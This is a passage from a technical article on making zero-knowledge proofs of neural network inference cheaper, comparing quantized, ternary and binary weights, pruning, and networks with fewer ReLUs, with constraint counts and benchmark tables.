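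In a small proof, the jump comes much earlier. A dedicated circuit for the training-data test, with two 16-bit tables, took 3.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 3.1 seconds for 4,096, because most of the work was committing to the tables. Shorter tables would probably reduce that time, but the same tables would be a negligible part of a proof for a whole language model.

If the prover does range checks by lookup, the work also falls in steps as numbers get shorter. With 8-bit chunks, a 16-bit number and a 12-bit number both take two lookups, and a number has to shrink to 8 bits to take only one. The work falls most smoothly in R1CS circuits that split numbers bit by bit, but only if the splits match the length of the numbers. With full-width splits like those in *Bionetta*, lower precision doesn't reduce the work.

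### Would training for low precision help?

Yoon and colleagues rounded finished models without retraining them, so their accuracy results apply only to post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training, might keep language models accurate with 8-bit or 10-bit activations, but there seems to be no published test of how it affects the resources needed for a proof.

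The nearest method is part of Hydra, a 2021 system for proving that a provider trained a network correctly. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Hydra rounds and freezes the weights of the lowest layers, retrains the rest of the network, then moves up layer by layer. The upper layers can learn to compensate for rounding errors below them, but a layer can't adapt once Hydra has rounded it. In quantization-aware training, all the weights keep adapting to the rounding until training ends.

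The timings suggest where such training would be worthwhile. For GPT-2 in DeepProve, it would save almost no time, because 8-bit models take as long to prove as 16-bit ones. It could help much more in a 31-bit field. If Qwen2.5-14B stayed accurate with 8-bit weights and 10-bit activations, every sum in its seven main matrix products would fit into one field element, even in the worst case. An R1CS prover would also benefit, through shorter bit splits or, if the weights are hidden, through denser packing of the kind that ZEN uses. (Weights limited to −1, 0 and 1 are a more extreme case, and a model usually has to be trained for them.)

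Training could also reduce the range of values rather than the number of bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, the RMSNorm table needed 24 bits because its inputs went up to 65,461. If the inputs stayed below about 256, a 16-bit table could use the same step size as the 24-bit one. A range penalty like those that keep polynomial activations stable might keep the inputs that small, though nobody seems to have tried it for this table.

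For image classifiers, *TeleSparse* (2025) shows that narrower ranges can be practical. It rewrites a network so that its activations cover a smaller range, which allows shorter lookup tables. It also sets many weights to zero. Together, these changes cut proving time by 46% and the prover's memory use by 67%, while accuracy fell by about 1%.

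## What do binary and ternary weights save?

When every weight is −1, 0 or 1, a neuron adds some of its inputs, subtracts others and skips the rest, so its weighted sum needs no multiplication. On ordinary processors, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Bitnet.cpp* that ternary language models run up to 6.25 times as fast as full-precision ones. The benefit for proofs is less predictable. In R1CS, multiplying by a hidden weight takes one constraint even if the weight is zero, and multiplying by a public weight takes none, whatever its value. For sum-check systems, Li, Liang and Dong (2024) calculate a 45-fold saving for one layer in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, but they assume far more zeros than real ternary models have. Nobody seems to have published proving times for a binary or ternary network.

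### What changes in a dot product

Suppose a neuron has inputs 127, −50, 25 and 60 and weights 1, 0, 1 and −1. Its weighted sum is 127 + 25 − 60 = 92. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) writes every output of a ternary layer this way, as the sum of the inputs with weight 1 minus the sum of those with weight −1. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, this removes almost 17 million multiplications per token.

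After the sum, the network still has to rescale the result, normalize it and apply an activation function. In a transformer, attention also multiplies activations by other activations, and ternary weights don't simplify those multiplications. Designers usually keep the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) at higher precision too. In *TernaryLM* (2026), a small ternary language model, quantizing the embeddings as well raised perplexity from 58.42 to 89.54.

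Low-bit weights shorten the sums, which helps even when the weights are public. With 256 inputs below 2⁸, a ternary neuron's sum is below 2¹⁶ instead of 2²⁴. If the circuit splits the sum into only as many bits as it needs, a ReLU that also rescales takes 18 R1CS constraints instead of 26.

Keeping sums small matters more in a 31-bit field such as BabyBear. With 8-bit weights, the longest sums in Qwen2.5-14B would fit into that field only if the activations had at most 10 bits. Ternary weights would raise that limit to 17 bits, so a prover could use the 12 or 14 bits that most models needed in the tests by Yoon and colleagues and still keep each sum in one field element.

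### How BitNet b1.58 chooses its weights

BitNet b1.58 is the best-known ternary design for language models. Its name refers to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the number of bits of information in a choice among three equally likely values. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), a study from Microsoft Research and two universities, gives the rule. For each weight matrix, the computer calculates the average magnitude γ, divides every weight by γ, rounds to the nearest integer and cuts off anything outside −1 to 1:

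ternary weight = clip(round(*w*/γ), −1, 1).

For a matrix with the weights 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.0, the average magnitude γ is 0.5. Dividing by γ gives 1.2, −0.2, 0.6 and −2.0, which round to 1, 0, 1 and −2. The cutoff then changes −2 to −1. A weight becomes zero when its magnitude is less than half of γ.

BitNet converts the activations to 8-bit integers, scaling them so that the largest magnitude becomes 127. For the activations 2.54, −1.00, 0.50 and 1.20, the factor is 127/2.54 = 50, which gives the four inputs in the example above. Multiplying their ternary sum, 92, by γ and dividing by 50 returns it to the original scale, giving 0.92.

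The original weights would have given 0.574. An error this large in every neuron would ruin most trained models, so BitNet applies the rule throughout training and uses straight-through gradients to update the stored full-precision weights.

The factor γ is a constant that a circuit can merge into its rescaling, but the factor of 50 depends on the input. *Bitnet.cpp* reproduces the trained model exactly only because it keeps the 8-bit rounding used in training. A proof of that exact model would have to show that no activation exceeds the claimed maximum in magnitude and that at least one equals it, which takes a range check for every activation. A designer could fix the scale in advance, as Yoon and colleagues did for other models, but would then have to test whether the model stays accurate.

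### Hidden and public weights in a circuit

If the weights are hidden, the prover must also show that they are ternary. Otherwise it could commit to arbitrary field elements, and limits that assume ternary weights would no longer prevent sums from wrapping around the field. The equation

*w*(*w* − 1)(*w* + 1) = 0

is enough, because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is. In R1CS it takes two constraints, *t* = *w* · *w* and *t* · *w* = *w*. Checking an 8-bit weight by its binary digits takes eight.

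A prover can use sum-check to show that all the weights are ternary at once, by proving that the sum of Ĩ(*r*, *j*)(*w*ⱼ³ − *w*ⱼ) over all positions *j* is zero. Here *r* is a random point from the verifier and Ĩ is the extension of the identity matrix. The sum-check uses the weights' extension in place of the individual weights, so each round's polynomial has degree 4 and the prover sends it as five field elements.

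The prover needs to do this only once per model, as long as later proofs use the same commitment. Xia and colleagues point out that zkLLM and DeepProve already commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment for every request. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reuses a proof about the weight matrix in later multiplications.

When the weights are hidden, an R1CS circuit can't skip the zeros or replace products with additions, even after the prover has shown that the weights are ternary. Its constraints are the same for every possible set of weights, so it needs one for each product of a weight and an input. A neuron with 256 hidden ternary weights takes 256 constraints for its products and 18 for its ReLU, or 274. With 8-bit weights it takes 282, so ternary weights save about 3%.

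Binary and ternary weights could save more on the commitment. A circuit that hashes its hidden weights, as ZEN's does, can first pack several weights into each field element. A 254-bit element has room for 31 weights of eight bits each or 126 ternary weights of two bits each, so with ternary weights the hash would process about a quarter as many elements. This would help most in small networks such as ZEN's digit classifier, where the commitment takes up almost the whole circuit.

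When the weights are public, the only saving in R1CS is the shorter ReLU. A Plonk-style circuit can also leave out the rows for terms with weight zero. It saves nothing on the other terms, since multiplying by 1 takes as many rows as multiplying by 117.

### How SpaGKR removes multiplications

A sum-check prover that treats ternary weights as ordinary field elements gains little from them, just as DeepProve gained almost nothing from 8-bit weights. Li and colleagues instead change the prover in their protocol, SpaGKR. It has a general version and one for linear layers, SpaGKR-LS, in which the prover's work is proportional to the number of nonzero weights.

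In a small example of the linear version, a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). For the input (2, 5, 1, 3), the outputs are 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 and 5 + 1 = 6. The verifier picks a random field element, say 4, and evaluates the extension of the outputs there, which gives −3 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 12.

The prover now combines the two rows of weights with the same coefficients, −3 and 4. The result is a single row *h*:

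- first entry: −3
- second entry: 4
- third entry: 3 + 4 = 7
- fourth entry: −3

Multiplying *h* by the input entry by entry and adding the products gives −6 + 20 + 7 − 9 = 12, as expected. The prover uses sum-check to prove this sum to the verifier.

Preparing *h* is most of the work because it uses the whole weight matrix, while the sum-check uses only two lists, each as long as the input. The prover skips any zero weights. Each remaining weight generally takes a multiplication and roughly one addition, but if the weights are ternary, the prover only adds or subtracts a coefficient, as in the third entry.

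For a matrix with *m* rows, *n* columns and *N* nonzero ternary weights, Li and colleagues count

*N* + 5*n* + log₂ *m* − 10 additions and 6*n* + 2*m* − 14 multiplications.

General weights take *N* more multiplications. A prover that ignores zeros does the same work as if *N* were *mn*.

One example uses a 512 by 1,024 matrix with 90% zeros and assumes that a multiplication takes 10 units of time and an addition takes 1. A prover that doesn't skip zeros needs 529,407 additions and 531,442 multiplications, or 5.84 million units. Skipping zeros reduces this to 653,000 units. Ternary weights remove another 52,429 multiplications, leaving 7,154. This brings the total to 129,000 units, a 45-fold reduction overall.

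The result depends heavily on the share of zeros. The following table applies the same formulas to other shares.

| Share of zeros | Ignoring zeros | Skipping zeros | Skipping zeros, ternary weights | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.84 million | 0.65 million | 0.13 million | 45× |
| 51% | 5.84 million | 2.90 million | 0.33 million | 18× |
| 40% | 5.84 million | 3.54 million | 0.39 million | 15× |
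| 30% | 5.84 million | 4.11 million | 0.44 million | 13× |
| none | 5.84 million | 5.84 million | 0.60 million | 9.7× |

With 40% zeros, the total is about 391,000 units. Skipping zeros alone reduces the work by a factor of only 1.65, and the rest of the saving comes from removing multiplications. Even a matrix of only −1s and 1s would reduce the work almost 10-fold.

### How many weights are zero

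Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 ternary language models. Zeros make up between 29.66% and 51.48% of the weights, with 42.19% in the 2-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58. At these shares, the formulas give gains of 13 to 18 times. The share also varies between layers of the same model. In *TernaryLM*, the middle layers have 60–62% zeros, and the last few have 45–52%.

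A 90% share of zeros is unlikely under BitNet's rule, which rounds a weight to zero if its magnitude is less than half the average. If the weights followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 31% would round to zero. BitNet's share is 42%, so its weights cluster more tightly around zero than a bell curve would predict, but reaching 90% would require almost all of them to be tiny compared with a few large ones.

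Developers can force more zeros during training. *Sparse-BitNet* describes half-billion-parameter ternary models trained with a minimum number of zeros in every group of eight weights. Requiring at least four zeros per group raised perplexity by 5.7%, and requiring at least five raised it by more than 10%. The 90% figure in the SpaGKR example is more typical of heavily pruned networks, whose remaining weights are usually not ternary.

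### What the operation count leaves out

The SpaGKR figures are calculations for one linear layer and one input. Li and colleagues didn't implement the protocol.

A proof for a language model usually covers many tokens. The prover must also combine the activations of all the tokens into a single list, which takes one multiplication and about one addition per activation. For the same 512-by-1,024 layer and 2,048 tokens, this adds 23 million units, which ternary weights don't reduce. Ternary weights with 40% zeros therefore cut the total by only 19%, from 28.9 million to 23.5 million units, compared with 93% for a single input. The saving is larger in layers with more outputs, because they have more weights per activation. In a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, ternary weights would cut the work to about a third.

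The tenfold price of a multiplication is also uncertain. On a graphics processor, Xia and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limits entry-by-entry field multiplication, in both a 31-bit and a 254-bit field. The processor spends its time moving numbers rather than multiplying them. If a multiplication took no longer than an addition, the gain for a single input with 40% zeros would be 3.2-fold instead of 15-fold. (A prover could still save memory traffic by storing each weight in two bits.)

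The baseline also overestimates the work for 8-bit weights, because it assumes a full field multiplication for each one. Multiplying a 254-bit number by an 8-bit one takes much less work than multiplying two 254-bit numbers, so a prover that used this would narrow the gap without any change to the model.

The count omits opening the commitment to the weights. In VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning steps, Xia and colleagues measured about 11.5 seconds for opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. Ternary weights leave the number of intermediate values unchanged, so for long inputs they would not reduce the larger of the two opening times.

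Binary and ternary weights should speed up witness generation, which includes running the network and is the largest part of zkLLM's work on a long prompt. Xia and colleagues suggest computing the witness with the fast integer units on AI chips whenever all values stay below the field's prime. Sums with ternary weights stay below it more easily than sums with 8-bit weights, but no one has measured how much time this would save with a ternary model.

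### Does the method reveal where the zeros are?

The general version of SpaGKR would reveal to the verifier which weights are zero. It treats a zero weight as a missing wire in the circuit, and the verifier in GKR must know the wiring to evaluate the polynomial that describes it.

A verifier who knew a ternary model's wiring would have most of the bits that store its secret weights. Georganas and colleagues store such a model with one bit per weight to mark whether it is nonzero, plus a sign bit for each nonzero weight. BitNet b1.58 takes 1.578 bits per weight in this format, so the wiring would reveal 63% of the stored bits, leaving only the signs secret.

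The general version also gains little when 40% of the entries are zero. Each round of sum-check merges pairs of entries, and a merged entry is sure to be zero only if both were. If the zeros are scattered at random, 16% of the entries are still zero after one round and less than 3% after two. The general version works much better when nonzero entries are rare.

SpaGKR-LS avoids both problems. The prover uses the zeros while preparing *h*, before any merging, and the verifier only needs the value of the weights' extension at one random point. A commitment that hides the weights can supply this value without showing where the zeros are. The prover's running time might still reveal the number of zeros, but that is much less sensitive than their positions.

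Hiding the positions of the zeros takes more than the protocol that Li and colleagues describe, though. They don't discuss zero knowledge for these positions, and ordinary sum-check messages reveal combinations of the hidden values unless the prover masks them. According to Solberg, Sable, which has no zero knowledge, would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs if its prover kept opening the same commitment to them. Ternary weights hold less information than 8-bit ones, so in principle fewer openings would determine them, although calculating the weights from so few openings might be very hard.

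### Binary networks in a prime field

A binary network limits both weights and activations to −1 and 1, which hardware stores as the bits 0 and 1. The product of two such values is 1 if their bits match and −1 if they don't, so a chip can compare the bits with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 for a match, and count the matches. *DBNN* (2026), a chip design for classifying nerve signals, calculates the sum of the products for a neuron with 256 inputs as 2*p* − 256, where *p* is the number of matches.

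With eight inputs, the bits 10110010 and 11100110 match in five places, so the dot product is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. A chip can do this with very simple logic, which is why binary networks are attractive for small devices.

In a prime field, the XNOR of two bits *a* and *b* is 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*, and their XOR is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Both contain the product *ab*, so if the weights are hidden, comparing a weight bit with an input bit takes one constraint in R1CS, the same as multiplying two long numbers. If the weights are public, the comparison becomes either *a* or 1 − *a* and needs no constraints. Counting the matches is a sum, so it needs no constraints in either case.

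The activation is the sign of the dot product, and it needs a range check. Binary networks normally apply batch normalization before taking the sign, which would be awkward to compute exactly. But the normalized value is at least zero exactly when the number of matches reaches a fixed threshold (or stays below it, if the normalization flips the sign), so a single comparison can replace both steps. *FOBNN* (2024), a system for running binary networks on private data, merges them this way.

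For 256 inputs, the difference between the count and the threshold fits into nine bits, including the sign. The top bit is the output, so the circuit needs nine constraints and no separate rescaling. The next table compares R1CS constraints for one neuron with 256 inputs, again with each bit decomposition as long as the number it splits.

| Network | Activation and rescaling | Products, if weights are hidden | Checking hidden weights, once per model |
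|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations, ReLU | 26 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Ternary weights, 8-bit activations, ReLU | 18 | 256 | 512 |
| Binary weights and activations, sign | 9 | 256 | 256 |

With public weights, the binary neuron needs about a third as many constraints as the 8-bit one. With hidden weights, the saving is only 6%, because the products take the same number of constraints in every row.

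Binary weights also reduce accuracy more than ternary ones. In *TernaryLM*, replacing the three weight values with −1 and 1 raised perplexity from 58.42 to 72.18, even though the activations still had more than two values.

### Binary networks in a binary field

Binius is a proof system that works in binary fields instead of the integers modulo a prime. The smallest binary field contains only 0 and 1, with XOR as addition and AND as multiplication. Comparing a hidden weight *a* with an activation *b* therefore takes no multiplication, since their XNOR is 1 + *a* + *b*.

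Larger binary fields contain the smaller ones. LambdaClass' *SNARKs on binary fields* describes how Binius uses this to pack many small values into one large element. For example, it can treat the four bits 0, 1, 1 and 1 as the single element 0111 of a 4-bit field. A 128-bit element holds 128 binary weights, whereas a prime-field prover that needs each weight separately uses a whole element of at least 31 bits for each one.

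Binius also makes it unnecessary to check that hidden binary weights are binary. The security of its commitment already guarantees that every value lies in the field the circuit prescribes, and the smallest field contains only 0 and 1. A ternary weight would still need a small check, because it takes two bits and the circuit would have to rule out one of their four combinations.

Counting the ones becomes the hard part in a binary field. Since 1 + 1 = 0, adding up 256 bits only shows whether the number of ones is odd or even. To get the full count, the circuit has to add binary numbers with carries, and each carry takes an AND. A standard counting circuit for 256 bits takes 255 ANDs, and comparing the count with the threshold takes a few more.

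With hidden weights, binary-field and prime-field circuits need almost the same number of multiplications. The prime-field circuit uses 256 to compare bits and none to count them, while the binary-field circuit uses none to compare them and 255 to count them. Binius reduces the size of the values, because each AND involves single bits that the prover can pack and commit to in bulk. With public weights, the prime-field circuit needs only the nine multiplications for the sign, far fewer than the binary-field circuit.

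BitNet is a worse match for Binius than a fully binary network. Its activations have 8 bits, so replacing multiplications with additions helps only if additions are easy to prove. They are in a prime field, but in a binary field, adding 256 8-bit numbers takes more than 2,000 ANDs for the carries, even before the circuit applies the hidden weights.

### The nearest measured systems

There are no timings for a ternary or binary network, so the closest evidence comes from provers for language models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and proves inference for a release of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. The model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. On one graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens.

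Per active parameter and token, FlashProve's proofs take about as long as Sable's proofs of models that use all their weights for every token. Sable's matrix products take 8-bit inputs, so FlashProve's weights, which are half as long, have not produced an obvious saving. But FlashProve also provides zero knowledge, which Sable lacks, and the two systems use different fields and text lengths, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shorter weights.

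## Can a network be built with fewer nonlinear steps?

A designer can keep ReLU and apply it to fewer values. In an R1CS proof with public weights, linear layers add almost no constraints, so a network with a tenth as many ReLUs needs about a tenth as many constraints. In secure two-party computation, where ReLUs are also slow, researchers have removed 90% of the ReLUs from an image classifier and lost about four points of accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured how long such a network takes to prove.

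### Applying ReLU to fewer values

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and applies ReLU to every output. With full-width splits, each ReLU takes 255 constraints, so the layer takes 255,000. The developers of Bionetta propose an encoder-decoder layer instead:

y = W_D · ReLU(W_E · x).

The encoder matrix W_E reduces the inputs to k hidden values, the layer applies ReLU to those values, and the decoder matrix W_D expands the results to m outputs. This reduces the number of ReLUs from m to k. With k = 100, the layer takes 25,500 constraints, a tenth as many as with m ReLUs.

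Lookups make the saving from using fewer ReLUs slightly smaller. With w-bit chunks, L ReLUs take roughly 2ʷ⁺¹ + 254L/w constraints, where the first term is for the table. The best chunk size is 11 bits for 1,000 ReLUs and 8 bits for 100, which gives about 27,200 and 3,700 constraints. Cutting the ReLUs tenfold therefore cuts the constraints about sevenfold, because a larger layer spreads the table's constraints over more ReLUs.

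A plain stack of these layers is no better than a narrow network. Nothing nonlinear happens between one layer's decoder and the next layer's encoder, so the two matrices merge into a single 100 by 100 matrix. The result is an ordinary network with 100 neurons per layer. When a layer has as many outputs as inputs, the developers therefore add the input to the output:

y = W_D · ReLU(W_E · x) + x.

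All 1,000 values now reach the next layer, whose encoder can combine them in new ways.

The 1,000 outputs also never need rescaling. Suppose the weights have 15 fractional bits and x has 30. The encoder's sums then have 45, and the ReLU drops 30 of them without extra work, leaving 15. Multiplying by the decoder's weights adds 15 more, so the outputs have 30 fractional bits, the same as x, and the layer can add the two directly.

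Bionetta requires public weights, but this layer would also save constraints if the weights were hidden. The two thin matrices contain 200,000 weights, compared with a million in the original matrix. At one constraint per product, the total would fall from 1,255,000 to 225,500.

### Layers for images

Image classifiers apply an activation at every position of every channel (one of the stacked images inside the network). 32 channels of 32 by 32 values require 32,768 ReLUs, which add 8.36 million constraints.

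A squeeze-and-excitation block, which comes from ordinary image classifiers, needs far fewer nonlinear steps. It averages each of the 32 channels into one number, and a small encoder-decoder network turns these averages into 32 factors between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's factor. With eight hidden values in the small network, *Bionetta*'s formula gives about 10,000 constraints for the activations and 32,768 for the multiplications, or about 43,000 in total.

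However, every position in a channel gets the same factor, so the block can't switch individual values on and off as ReLU does. The developers suggest averaging over the cells of a grid instead, which makes the block more flexible but requires more activations. The multiplications also add fractional bits without producing digits to drop, and the developers object to polynomial activations for the same reason.

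Their other design cuts the image into a grid of blocks and passes each block through an encoder-decoder layer. With a 4 by 4 grid and 64 hidden values per block, the layer has 1,024 ReLUs and takes about 261,000 constraints, 32 times fewer than the ordinary layer. But the encoder-decoder layer needs many more weights. Each block contains 2,048 values, so the encoder and decoder matrices have 262,144 weights in total even if all blocks share them, compared with 9,216 for an ordinary convolution with 3 by 3 filters and 32 channels.

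### What Bionetta's benchmarks measure

The developers acknowledge that an encoder-decoder layer loses some accuracy and argue that the loss is insignificant in a suitable architecture, but they report no experiment that supports this. Their accuracy test ran each benchmark model on 100,000 random inputs and compared the circuit's output with TensorFlow's. The largest relative error was 0.5% with 15 fractional bits and 0.004% with 30. The circuit computes the network's output accurately, but the test doesn't measure how well a network with the new layers classifies images.

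The benchmarks don't use the new layers either. They compare standard networks in several frameworks on a 16-thread server processor, with proving times in seconds. zkCNN is a GKR-based prover for image classifiers.

| Network | Bionetta | zkCNN | zkml | ezkl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected digit classifier | 3.05 | 3.45 | 1,100 | 1,310 |
| LeNet5 | 3.75 | 1.05 | 185 | 535 |
| Reduced VGG11 | 7.70 | 4.10 | 1,580 | 2,650 |
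| ResNet18 | 14.1 | not supported | 1,660 | 6,840 |
| MobileNetV2 | 24.5 | not supported | 1,135 | 14,320 |

Bionetta's proofs are smaller than a kilobyte, compared with 23 to 43 kilobytes for zkCNN. On an iPhone 14 Pro, Bionetta proved ResNet18 in 13.6 seconds and MobileNetV2 in 23 seconds. But it supports only a limited set of building blocks, while ezkl and zkml support a much wider range of models.

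Public weights explain only part of Bionetta's lead over ezkl. The developers estimate that ResNet18 would take 270 seconds with its weights as unknowns. That is 19 times longer than with public weights, but still 25 times faster than ezkl.

When weights are public, activations account for most of the constraints. The digit classifier has about 6,000 ReLUs, which should take 1.53 million constraints without lookups, and the developers counted 1.57 million.

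Whether MobileNetV2 or ResNet18 needs fewer constraints depends on whether the weights are public. MobileNetV2 was designed to use few multiplications so that it would run well on phones. Its blocks widen the data before the activation and narrow it afterwards, the reverse of an encoder-decoder layer. When the weights are unknowns, MobileNetV2 takes 7.97 million constraints and ResNet18 takes 37.85 million. With public weights, MobileNetV2 takes 2.78 million and ResNet18 takes 1.16 million.

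The developers' earlier blog post, *Benchmarking Bionetta, the client-side zkML framework*, includes more extreme cases. Bionetta generated proofs 421 times faster than ezkl for a network with large matrices but only ten activations, and 6.1 times faster for a network with many activations as well as many weights. Compiling a circuit in Bionetta could take 2,000 times as long as in ezkl or zkml, but each model is compiled only once.

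### Pruning and rescaling a trained network

In Plonk-style systems, linear layers take many rows, so removing only the activations saves less. TeleSparse keeps all the activations of a trained network but prunes its weights (sets the least important ones to zero) and then shortens its lookup tables.

TeleSparse's circuit uses one row per weight and leaves out the rows for weights that are zero. SpaGKR also skips zeros, but in the prover's sum-check calculations. One of the two pruning methods estimates how much removing each weight would increase the network's error, removes the weights with the smallest effect, and adjusts the rest to compensate.

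The second step, "teleportation", uses the fact that ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any positive c. If a neuron's incoming weights shrink by some factor and its outgoing weights grow by the same factor, the network's output stays the same. For example, suppose two neurons receive the input 10:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 × 8 = 80, then 80 × 0.1 = 8 | 10 × 0.5 = 5, then 5 × 2 = 10 | 18 |
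| After | 10 × 0.8 = 8, then 8 × 1 = 8 | 10 × 0.5 = 5, then 5 × 2 = 10 | 18 |

The largest input to a ReLU falls from 80 to 8. With TeleSparse's step size of 1/4,096, a table covering 0 to 80 has 327,681 entries, while one covering 0 to 8 has 32,769. But neuron A loses some precision, because the step size stays the same and its outgoing weight now multiplies any rounding error by 1 instead of 0.1.

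TeleSparse finds good factors by changing each one slightly, measuring how the range of activation inputs changes, and moving the factors in the direction that narrows it. Tiny-ViT, a small vision transformer, has about 10,000 factors and 5 million weights. Its activation, GELU, doesn't scale exactly as ReLU does, so TeleSparse adds a penalty for changing the network's output.

The developers tested both steps with ezkl. "Pruned" means that half the weights are zero.

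| Network and dataset | Unchanged | Teleported | Pruned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 120 GB, 564 s | 73 GB, 430 s | 61 GB, 368 s | 40 GB, 307 s |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 139 GB, 779 s | 138 GB, 757 s | 85 GB, 473 s | 57 GB, 358 s |

*TeleSparse* reports in its abstract that it reduced memory by 67% and time by 46%, which are the results for ResNet-20. For MobileNetV1, the reductions were 59% in memory and 54% in time. Tiny-ViT, tested on ImageNet, was too large for one circuit, so the developers split it into 24 parts and proved each separately. Average memory per part fell by 45%, from 650 to 357 gigabytes, and average time fell by 20%, from 1,087 to 869 seconds.

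Teleportation alone saved almost no memory on MobileNetV1, but after pruning it cut the remaining memory by a third. A likely reason is that ezkl rounds the number of rows up to a power of two, and both the constraints and the lookup table have to fit in those rows. A shorter lookup table doesn't save memory while the constraints still need that many rows.

The reported accuracy loss of about 1% is relative to the unpruned circuit's accuracy. Pruning lowered ResNet-20's accuracy inside the circuit from 67.9% to 67.2% and Tiny-ViT's from 71.4% to 70.7%. Both pruned networks were 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the floating-point originals, because the circuit's rounding also reduces accuracy. Pruning 75% of ResNet-20's weights lowered its accuracy to 66.3% and saved another 11 gigabytes, but only three more seconds.

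Some of these savings may overlap with those from removing redundant checks, which cut proving time by up to 72.8% in tests by Xue and colleagues.

Pruning also reveals roughly how many weights are zero, because this can be estimated from the size of the verification key, the data that a verifier uses to check proofs. TeleSparse considers this leak minor and suggests hiding it with dummy constraints, which would undo some of the saving. If the weights are hidden, a verifier also can't rebuild the key to check that it describes the right network, because the key contains commitments to the weights.

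### Choosing which ReLUs to keep

Most research on removing ReLUs comes from private inference, in which a server runs a network on data it can't read. *DeepReDuce* (2021) removes whole layers of ReLUs and uses distillation to recover accuracy. *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference* (Cho, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) chooses individual ReLUs during training and replaces them with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

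Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoReP*, replace individual ReLUs with quadratic polynomials. Each activation computes

m · ReLU(x) + (1 − m) · g(x),

where g is the polynomial and m is either 0 or 1. Training adjusts a hidden score for each activation, and m is 1 when the score is positive. The loss includes a penalty as long as the network has more ReLUs than its budget allows. Since m jumps between two values and has no useful slope, training uses a smooth substitute for the gradient, much as quantization-aware training does.

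An activation whose score is near zero could switch back and forth with every update. To prevent this, AutoReP changes m from 1 to 0, which removes the ReLU, only when the score falls to −0.003. It changes m from 0 to 1 only when the score rises above 0.003, so a ReLU that was removed too early can still return.

AutoReP fits g to the inputs that each channel receives. If they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best quadratic is approximately

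g(x) = 0.2x²/σ + 0.5x + 0.2σ.

For σ = 1, g(2) is 2 and g(−2) is 0, the same as ReLU, while g(0) is 0.2 instead of 0.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, as compiled by Peng and colleagues. Their unmodified ResNet-18 has 491,520 ReLUs and scores 77.8%.

| Method | Replacement for ReLU | 49,000–50,000 ReLUs | 12,000–13,000 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepReDuce* | linear, by layer | 69.5% | 65.0% |
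| Cho and colleagues | identity, one by one | 73.8% | 66.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | quadratic, one by one | 75.5% | 74.9% |

On ImageNet, AutoReP reduced the ReLUs in EfficientNet-B2 from 8.8 million to 50,000, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.5%.

AutoReP's advantage at small budgets comes mainly from its quadratic polynomials. When Peng and colleagues used linear replacements, accuracy at 12,900 ReLUs was 67.8%, only 1.2 points above Cho and colleagues' result. The quadratic version still has a nonlinear step at every position, and almost 479,000 of those steps are squares.

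### Would these networks be faster to prove?

There seem to be no published tests of these methods with a prover, but the R1CS counts from earlier sections give an estimate. With full-width splits and public weights, the original ResNet-18 would take about 125 million constraints for its activations. Keeping 49,900 ReLUs and making the rest linear, as Cho and colleagues do, would reduce this to 12.7 million.

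Linear replacements suit such a proof because the numbers grow slowly. With 8-bit weights and a fan-in of 256, each linear layer adds 16 bits, so a 254-bit field has room for about 15 consecutive layers. Squaring a number doubles its length, so AutoReP's network would have to rescale repeatedly. If the circuit rescaled in every third layer, each square would need about 86 constraints on average. The network, which has 12,900 ReLUs, would then need about 44 million constraints. That is more than three times as many as the linear version with 49,900 ReLUs, and the accuracy is only 1.2 points higher. The number of ReLUs alone is therefore a poor predictor of proving time.

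If the weights are hidden, removing every ReLU from this ResNet-18 would reduce the number of R1CS constraints by only 18%. The network performs about 555 million multiplications by weights, and each would still need a constraint.

Reducing the number of layers might help more. A designer can merge two linear layers into one when no activation separates them. *Making Models Shallow Again* (2023) presents a training method that replaces deep blocks with shallow ones where the ReLUs matter least. Compared with the best earlier ReLU-reduction methods, it reduced ReLUs by up to 1.73 times and depth by up to 1.6 times, without a significant loss of accuracy. In a sum-check proof, fewer layers would mean fewer sum-checks and fewer intermediate values to commit to.

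### Searching for networks that are fast to prove

A computer can also search through many possible designs. CryptoNAS and Sphynx, two projects for private inference, search for accurate networks with few ReLUs, and newer work in that field optimizes for predicted running time. No published search seems to optimize for measured proving time.

Such a search would require timings for each kind of layer. *Benchmarking CNN Components in EZKL*, by Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues, measured eight kinds. ReLU took 5.2 seconds and a polynomial activation 4.7, while average pooling took 83, batch normalization 137 and max-pooling 261. The inputs differed in size, so the times aren't strictly comparable. A designer can also merge batch normalization into a neighboring layer after training, so its time matters less.

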